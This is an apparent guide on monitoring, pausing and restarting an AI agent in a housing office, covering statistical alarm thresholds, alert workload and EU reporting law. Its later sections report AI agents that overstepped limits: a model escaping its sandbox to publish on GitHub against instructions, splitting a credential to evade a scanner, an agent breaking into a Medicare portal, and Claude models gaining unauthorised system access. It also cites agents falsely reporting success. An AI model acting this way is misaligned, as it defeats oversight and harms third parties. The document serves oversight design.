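Agents that wrongly report success are especially hard to catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell false reports of success from true ones. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The judges took a long, complicated series of actions as a sign that the work was done. The office should therefore confirm success from the case record.

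Model judges are also poor at identifying the kind of harm. In *AgentDoG*, GPT-5.2 chose the right category for 31% of unsafe runs, and the best model trained for the task did so for 59%, so a person should decide which limit each harm counts against.

### From a log entry to a pause

Since many alarms are false, the first response should take little effort. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a set value. The alarm can halt the model or trigger a check by a stronger checker or a person. For disclosures, the housing office could use these five steps, whose triggers are illustrative.

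| Step | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Log the event | The software blocks a message, or a judge flags one |
| Alert the rent-support manager | A reviewer confirms one inappropriate disclosure |
| Require approval for each message | Four disclosures in two days, or five found in 30 days |
| Pause one function: all messages | Six disclosures in the first 200 checked cases, or one medical letter or bank statement sent to a landlord or employer |
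| Pause the agent | The same fault appears in messages and decisions, or the logs stop arriving |

Mohammadi suggests tightening controls before a budget runs out, much as an operating system slows programs when memory is short. As the budget shrinks, the system could hold back low-value actions, group approvals or send more cases to a person. The housing agent could stop sending optional document requests once it had used half its delay budget.

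The medical letter in the table triggers escalation after a single event, because a threshold based on a count would require several more victims before the office acted. Claude Code has a comparable category of actions that its judge should never approve, including sending secrets outside the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

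A single-event trigger works badly if it reacts to unconfirmed alarms. A judge with a 3% false-alarm rate, checking one letter for each of the 2,000 cases, would wrongly stop the agent about 60 times a month. The software can hold a letter flagged before sending while a caseworker reads it. If a medical letter has already gone out, the office should pause messages before investigating.

When errors are smaller and more frequent, a single one is almost no evidence that the agent has become worse, so the office needs a statistical trigger that compares the number of errors with the number it expected.

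### Four disclosures in two days

Suppose the office allows ten inappropriate disclosures over a month of 20 working days and, for now, that it learns of each one at once. A useful first measure is the spending rate:

spending rate = share of the budget used ÷ share of the period that has passed

Four disclosures in two days use 40% of the budget in 10% of the month, which is four times the planned rate. At that pace the budget would last five days.

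Chance can also produce such a cluster. At the planned rate, the office expects one disclosure every two days. If disclosures are independent, four or more will occur in about 1.9% of two-day periods. That sounds rare, but the office makes ten such checks a month:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.019)^10 ≈ 17%

A false alarm every six months or so is acceptable if it only means that a caseworker approves messages for a day, but not if it stops work for every family.

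The check is also poor at catching moderate faults. If the agent's disclosure rate quadrupled, the check would have a 57% chance of catching it in the first two days, compared with 14% if the rate only doubled.

Incomplete detection makes false alarms more likely. If disclosures occur at four times the budgeted rate but reviewers find only half of them, they will find about two in two days. Chance would produce that count in 9% of two-day periods even at the budgeted rate, so setting the alarm at two would raise the monthly risk of a false alarm from 17% to 61%.

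### A test that allows continuous checking

The two-day check forgets everything before the current period. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, keeps a running total and allows the office to look after every case. The office first names an acceptable disclosure rate, here 0.5%, and an unacceptable one, 1.5%. After each case it calculates how much better the second rate explains the record than the first:

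evidence ratio = (1.5 ÷ 0.5)^disclosures × (98.5 ÷ 99.5)^clean cases

Each disclosure triples the ratio, and each clean case reduces it by about 1%. The office also chooses its error rates. With a 1% chance of pausing a good agent and a 5% chance of clearing a bad one, the two lines are approximately:

pause line = (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.01 = 95

clear line = 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.05

With six disclosures in the first 200 checked cases, the ratio is about 103, so the office pauses the agent's messages. With five, the ratio is about 34 and checking continues. An agent with no disclosures is cleared after 296 cases, and each disclosure delays clearance by about 110 cases.

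If an agent's true rate was 1.5%, the test would run for about 700 cases on average, or seven days if reviewers checked all 100 cases a day. The agent would make about ten disclosures in that time, so the budget would stop it at roughly the same point. The test has a clearer advantage for serious faults. At a rate of 5%, it would usually pause messages after about 110 cases and five or six disclosures, whereas the budget would allow ten. If reviewers checked only 20 cases a day, all of these times would be five times as long.

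After clearing the agent, the office has to start a new test, and each new test carries a risk of a false pause. A good agent takes about 640 cases to pass a test, so the office would run about 37 tests a year, with up to a 30% chance of at least one false pause.

The test also depends on reviewers' accuracy. If they found only half of the disclosures, an agent with a true rate of 1.5% would appear to have a 0.75% rate and would pass the test more than four times out of five. An office that knows its reviewers find half should test 0.25% against 0.75% instead.

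### Evidence as winnings

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Fairness monitors that are only pointwise sound, meaning their guarantee holds for each check separately, have the same weakness. Newer tests stay valid however often the office checks and whenever it decides to stop.

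The newer tests treat evidence as winnings from a bet. The office starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's disclosure rate is at most 0.5%. It can use the evidence ratio as its bet, so that each disclosure triples the money and each clean case costs about 1% of it. If the true rate is exactly 0.5%, gains and losses cancel out on average:

0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × (0.985 ÷ 0.995) = 1

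The current balance is called an e-value. Fair bets don't increase the balance on average, and the chance that they ever turn $1 into $100 is at most 1 in 100. The office can therefore check the balance after every case for years and raise the alarm at $100, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 1%. Six disclosures in 200 cases would bring the balance to $103.

The guarantee doesn't require independent cases. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves this for a deployed agent, provided that the chance of an event, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds the reference rate. Its method spreads the bet over many possible higher rates, so an operator doesn't have to guess a single rate, such as 1.5%, for a faulty agent. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies the same idea within an agent's run. An operator can check the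 alarm after a search, a tool call or a batch of runs, then stop the agent or send the case to a person.

A long good record can make the simplest version slow to detect a new fault. After 300 clean cases, the balance is about five cents, and a new fault would have to raise it to $100. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by dividing the dollar among many possible starting dates, so some of the money is still unspent when the fault begins.

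The paper applies its tests to an AI system that reads clinical notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, including whether their housing is stable. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement varied from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The tests checked the claim that accuracy reached 83% in every group making up at least 5% of the cases. An automated auditor chose each new example from the groups it rated most likely to fall short, and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In the best conditions, the tests needed only about 20 examples to reach a conclusion.

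Passing an audit is weaker evidence about a system than failing one. In simulations where the system had a weakness, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed it because they rarely checked where the weakness was. If the housing office audits only complete files, its agent may pass without being tested on the difficult ones.

Watching many signals also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten signals at 1% each, the total risk could approach 10%. The standard correction raises the threshold for each signal from $100 to $1,000. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) study two alternatives in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*. Averaging the ten balances and waiting for $100 is never slower than the standard correction. Multiplying them is much faster when many signals are slightly bad, since ten balances of $1.60 multiply to about $110. But the housing office should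 use the average, because multiplying is safe only for independent signals, and one faulty template can cause both bounced letters and complaints.

### What a false pause costs

The 1% and 5% error rates above are conventional choices. An office can instead derive its thresholds from the cost of each mistake. It should act when:

odds of a fault > cost of a false pause ÷ cost of a missed fault

Suppose a missed fault leads to ten extra disclosures before the next review, costing $600 each and $6,000 in total. Approving every message for a day when nothing is wrong costs $600 in staff time. Pausing all messages without cause costs $12,000, mostly because families wait longer for decisions. The office should then require approvals when the odds of a fault exceed 0.1 and pause messages when they exceed 2.

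The office calculates the odds of a fault by multiplying the prior odds, meaning the odds before it looked at the record, by the evidence ratio. If a fault is present in one of every 50 two-day periods, the prior odds are 1 to 49. All figures are illustrative.

| Disclosures in 200 cases | Evidence ratio | Odds of a fault | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 0.08 | Alert the manager |
| 4 | 11 | 0.23 | Approve each message |
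| 5 | 34 | 0.69 | Approve each message |
| 6 | 103 | 2.1 | Pause all messages |

Four disclosures therefore justify requiring approvals even though the agent is probably fine, because approvals cost little. When the possible harm is grave, the same reasoning supports acting on a single event. If a miss costs $600,000, the office should pause messages when the odds of a real problem exceed 0.02, so a warning with a 25% chance of being right easily justifies a pause.

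The weak point is the values assigned to staff time and disclosures. The office pays for staff time, but most of the harm from a disclosure falls on the tenant, so an office that counts only its own expenses will set its thresholds too high. The people who approve the budget charges should approve these values in the same way, and should check how much the threshold depends on the guess about how common faults are. If one period in ten contained a fault, an evidence ratio of 18 would justify a pause, and five disclosures would be enough.

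### More alerts than anyone can read

A threshold works only if someone reads the alerts it triggers. Suppose the housing agent takes 10,000 actions a month, ten of them dangerous. Caseworkers have 30 hours a month to read alerts, and each alert takes 15 minutes, so they can read 120. The table applies the error rates of Claude Code's checks to this example for illustration only.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
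|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Alerts that caseworkers can read | 120 of 858 | All 48 |
| Dangerous actions that reach a reader | 1.3 | 8.3 |

The more sensitive check finds more dangerous actions, but caseworkers see far fewer of them. Reading faster wouldn't solve this, because they would have about two minutes per alert to get through all 858.

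People also become less attentive as requests pile up. In a study that Anthropic describes in its announcement of the new default, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands during coding tasks. One request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the automated judge blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own files, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. But the decline within sessions suggests that reviewers may miss more dangerous requests if an office handles more alerts by giving the same people more to approve.

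Among flagged real sessions, Anthropic also found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

One remedy is to let the agent resolve most false alarms without involving a person. When the judge in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. Claude Code calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The housing agent could likewise redraft a letter without the flagged sentence and alert a caseworker only if the new draft also failed.

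For the remaining alerts, the office should set thresholds according to how many hours its staff have to review them. Caseworkers should read the most serious alerts first, plus a small random sample of the rest so that the office can see what it is missing. A held message should stay held until someone has read it. If staff still can't keep up with the alerts, the agent should take on fewer new cases. Raising a threshold would also shorten the queue, but the director should approve that in writing, with an estimate of how many more harms the office will miss.

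## Pausing the agent, notifying people and restarting

When a signal crosses a threshold for pausing the agent, switching it off is only the first step. Letters may still be queued, deadlines keep running, and the people the agent has already harmed may not know about it.

### The steps in order

1. Staff stop new actions by withdrawing the agent's access to every tool that writes. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough, because that relies on the agent to obey. Staff also hold queued letters and freeze automatic deadlines. Otherwise the 14-day limit on document requests could close the files of families who had replied on time.
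2. They settle or reverse whatever the agent left half done. If it has recorded an approval but not ordered the payment, a caseworker checks the file and then orders the payment or cancels the approval.
3. They stop any sub-agents. The housing agent's scope bans them, but staff should check anyway. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that started a second coding session inside its own. A stop command that reached only the first session might leave the second running.
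4. They copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the model's version number before anyone tries a fix, since a fix can erase evidence of the cause.
5. Caseworkers take over the open cases, starting with the families who face eviction soonest.
6. Staff find everyone affected, searching from the day the fault began and not the day someone noticed it. If an update introduced the fault ten working days earlier, they have about 1,000 applications to search. They tell people as they find them, without waiting for a full explanation.
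7. The office repairs the harm. It reopens wrongful refusals, pays missing support and contacts anyone who received a wrong letter.
8. The office decides whether to restart the agent, and with which functions.

The first four steps should take minutes, while the search and the repairs can take weeks. The office doesn't have to finish every repair before restarting the agent, but it should know by then whom the fault harmed.

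Staff can't reverse everything an agent does. OpenAI told the same model to post its results in a programming contest only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the model published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

### Preparing before launch

Before launch, the office needs a stop switch outside the agent's control and at least two people on every shift authorised to use it. It also needs letter templates, direct phone numbers for the vendor and the privacy regulator, and a rota for deciding applications by hand. For security incidents, the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, recommends automated responses that are approved in advance and narrow in scope. The housing office could likewise let software pause outgoing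 messages at night but leave the decision to stop the agent completely to a person.

A written plan is weak evidence that a pause would work. In 2024, the Australian National Audit Office reported that 82% of the government entities it counted said they had an incident response plan. But its audit of two agencies found that neither was well placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Cyber Daily reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance advise organisations to test their plans and train their teams.

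The office can rehearse a pause by adding 20 invented applications at different stages, ordering a stop without warning the staff on shift, and counting the writes the agent makes after the order. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a month takes about one a minute during working hours, so if staff need 20 minutes to find the person with the password, it will take about 20 more. Staff should then work by hand for an afternoon to find out which tasks they can no longer do without the agent.

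### What a pause costs

Pausing the agent can itself harm people. Suppose 100 applications arrive each working day and staff can decide 40 without the agent. The queue grows by 60 a day, so a five-day pause leaves 300 applications waiting.

The queue remains after the agent restarts. If the agent normally decides 75 applications a day and passes 25 to caseworkers who have time for 15 more, the caseworkers need 20 working days to clear a queue of 300. The agent could decide the 225 or so routine cases in the queue much faster, but a remaining fault could then affect all of those families before anyone had checked the first decision.

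The office can often pause only some of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent makes 75 decisions a day, approving 42 cases and refusing 33. If the office pauses only refusals, caseworkers receive those 33 cases in addition to their usual 25.

| | Full stop | Pausing refusals only |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for caseworkers each day | 100 | 58 |
| Applications waiting after five days | 300 | 90 |
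| Working days to clear the queue afterwards | 20 | 6 |
| Total waiting, in working days | 3,750 | 495 |

The last row adds up the applications still waiting at the end of each day until the queue is gone.

Pausing only the agent's refusals is right when it is wrongly turning away eligible families but its approvals are still sound. A five-day full stop would also delay 210 approvals, adding 3,255 days of waiting in total, or 15.5 days per approval. A full stop is justified despite this delay when the agent may be harming people whatever it decides, for example by mixing up families' files. The office should also stop everything if the logs have failed, because nobody can then tell which functions are safe.

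During a partial pause, caseworkers should keep checking a sample of approvals, because wrongful approvals can also hurt families if the office later asks for the money back. Caseworkers may also guess that a routine file in their queue is one the agent would have refused, and lean towards refusing it. Mixing in some files that the agent would approve makes this harder to guess.

The people the agent would have refused also have to wait. In the birthplace example, they were 50% of applicants born abroad and 40% of those born in the country, so a pause on refusals would delay a larger share of applicants born abroad. The office could limit the harm by paying provisional support to families close to eviction.

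Customers of AI companies also complain when a service stops. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* describes the reaction when Anthropic suspended its newest models in June 2026. The head of one email security company doubted that Anthropic needed to restrict access yet.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic paused and resumed work

The OpenAI model that published its contest results was built to work alone for long periods, and OpenAI was testing it internally. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, to reach GitHub. In another task, when a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces, reassembled them later, and stated that it was doing so to get around the scanner. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this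 behaviour, and controls that checked one action at a time were a poor defence against it.

OpenAI paused internal use of this model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. It restored limited access based on these results.

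OpenAI assigned the severity rating itself, and one of the "low-severity" misses was harmless partly by luck. The model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

Anthropic paused work after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July 2026. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an outside company's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out different conditions for resuming each kind of work.

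| What Anthropic paused | Status on 31 August | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Its own cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed after a brief pause | Software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person; stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed | Testers follow new rules, such as no internet access by default and a check of the sandbox before each test |
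| Higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise | Most training resumed, after several weeks | Similar blocking software; some environments still need a manual review or a newer version of the software |

The pauses did not cover released models or lower-risk training. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month in April, because new environments were arriving faster than it could vet them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and required every repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training.

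OpenAI began a wider pause in August. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It moved safety and alignment work to its secured environments first. The housing office could likewise begin with the function that helps families most, which is probably approvals.

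These accounts come from the companies. Even Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) relies on Anthropic's post, so outsiders can't confirm that each safeguard was working before the related work resumed.

### The Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how long it can take for people to learn of a harm. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked its access to some data, the agent broke in and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates this to 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in eastern Australia). The agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

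On 23 November, the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and messages about the breach. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody noticed until OpenAI reviewed old runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI investigated before notifying the government |
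| 10 to 15 September | Over 5 days | Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the email, confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline |

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and began to validate it after the weekend. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and the public on 24 September, when Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported the announcement. The breach turned out to be minor, but while the email was unread, nobody at the agency could know that, and the weakness stayed open.

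OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that it is better to inform people even when information is incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he accepted the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Kwon also said live monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

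Finding everyone affected after an incident is expensive. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, though it had not released the full report. It also plans a new AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report rogue models immediately, but no such duty exists yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only call for officials to consider such a duty and set no start date.

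Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That protection could remove one reason for companies to investigate for a month before telling anyone. The same article says police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Legal duties to suspend and report

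In the European Union, the housing office would have to report many disclosures under the GDPR. A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Under Article 33, the office must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The only exception is a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The office may send the details in stages, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify delaying the first notification.

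If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the office to tell them too, without undue delay. An email that gave a landlord his tenant's diagnosis would probably require the office to notify both the authority and the tenant. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, with a 96-hour deadline, so an operator should check which rule is in force.

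Article 26 of the AI Act adds duties for deployers of high-risk systems, such as the housing office. If a deployer has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The wording refers to the whole system, so an office that pauses only refusals should ask the authority whether that is enough. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

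A serious incident brings further duties. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In the housing office, unlawful discrimination could count as a breach of fundamental rights obligations, but a tactless letter probably would not. The office must immediately inform the provider of any such breach, and then inform the authority.

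Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident to the authority as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so releasing a fix before then could break the law.

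The EU has postponed Article 26 along with other high-risk duties, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so it will apply to the housing office from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether Article 73 still applies from 2 August 2026, for the same reason as with Article 86. The GDPR's duties cover only personal data, so they would not have applied to the aggregate statistics in the Medicare case.

Deadlines don't guarantee prompt notice. Between July 2019 and June 2025, Services Australia processed only 27% of its confirmed data breaches within the required time, according to an audit reported in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*.

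### When to restart

Before the agent returns, the office should be able to show that:

- staff can reproduce the fault in a copy of the old system but not in the repaired one
- the repaired agent also passes test files that whoever wrote the fix has never seen
- the monitor catches planted examples of the fault
- staff know who was harmed, and a named person is responsible for each repair

A quiet period after the fix is much weaker evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose the faulty agent sent a medical letter to a landlord in one case out of 2,000, or about once a month. If the fix did nothing, the chance of two quiet weeks with 1,000 cases would be:

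(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 61%

If an office gave the fix a 50% chance of working, two weeks without an incident should raise that to only about 62%. The office would need about 6,000 cases without an incident, or three months, before a useless fix had less than a 5% chance of looking successful. That would take six months if reviewers noticed only half of such letters. A cautious restart provides even less information, because at 20 cases a day, a useless fix would have a 90% chance of getting through two weeks without an incident.

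Staff can learn more by recreating the conditions that caused the fault. Suppose the old agent leaked in a quarter of runs on files where the medical letter and the tenancy agreement were uploaded together. If the fix did nothing, the chance of 11 clean runs on such files would be about 4% (0.75^11). An afternoon of tests could therefore be more convincing than months of operation without incident, though only about that fault.

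OpenAI offered both kinds of evidence for its long-running model. The replay test was stronger, although it used a small set and a replayed model does not always repeat its misbehaviour. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. It didn't publish the number of sessions or the earlier rate of such incidents, so outsiders can't tell how unusual it was to go several weeks without one.

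Tests can also miss new faults. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as that seen in its incidents. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution. The housing office should therefore restart the agent in stages, first with approvals, then with refusals that a caseworker checks one by one, and only later with refusals checked by sample.

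One person should be able to stop the agent, but nobody should restart it alone. The rent-support manager has 300 applications waiting, the vendor wants its product back in use, and the policy lead who wrote the fix is likely to think it works. All three should give evidence. The director and an auditor from outside the team should then decide together, and either should be able to refuse.

The office also needs a rule for dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for longer. When the monitor in OpenAI's new system pauses a session, the user can examine the session and let the model continue. This is reasonable when the user would bear most of the harm. In the housing office the harm would fall on a tenant, so a caseworker with 40 files waiting should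 need a second person's agreement to dismiss the alarm.
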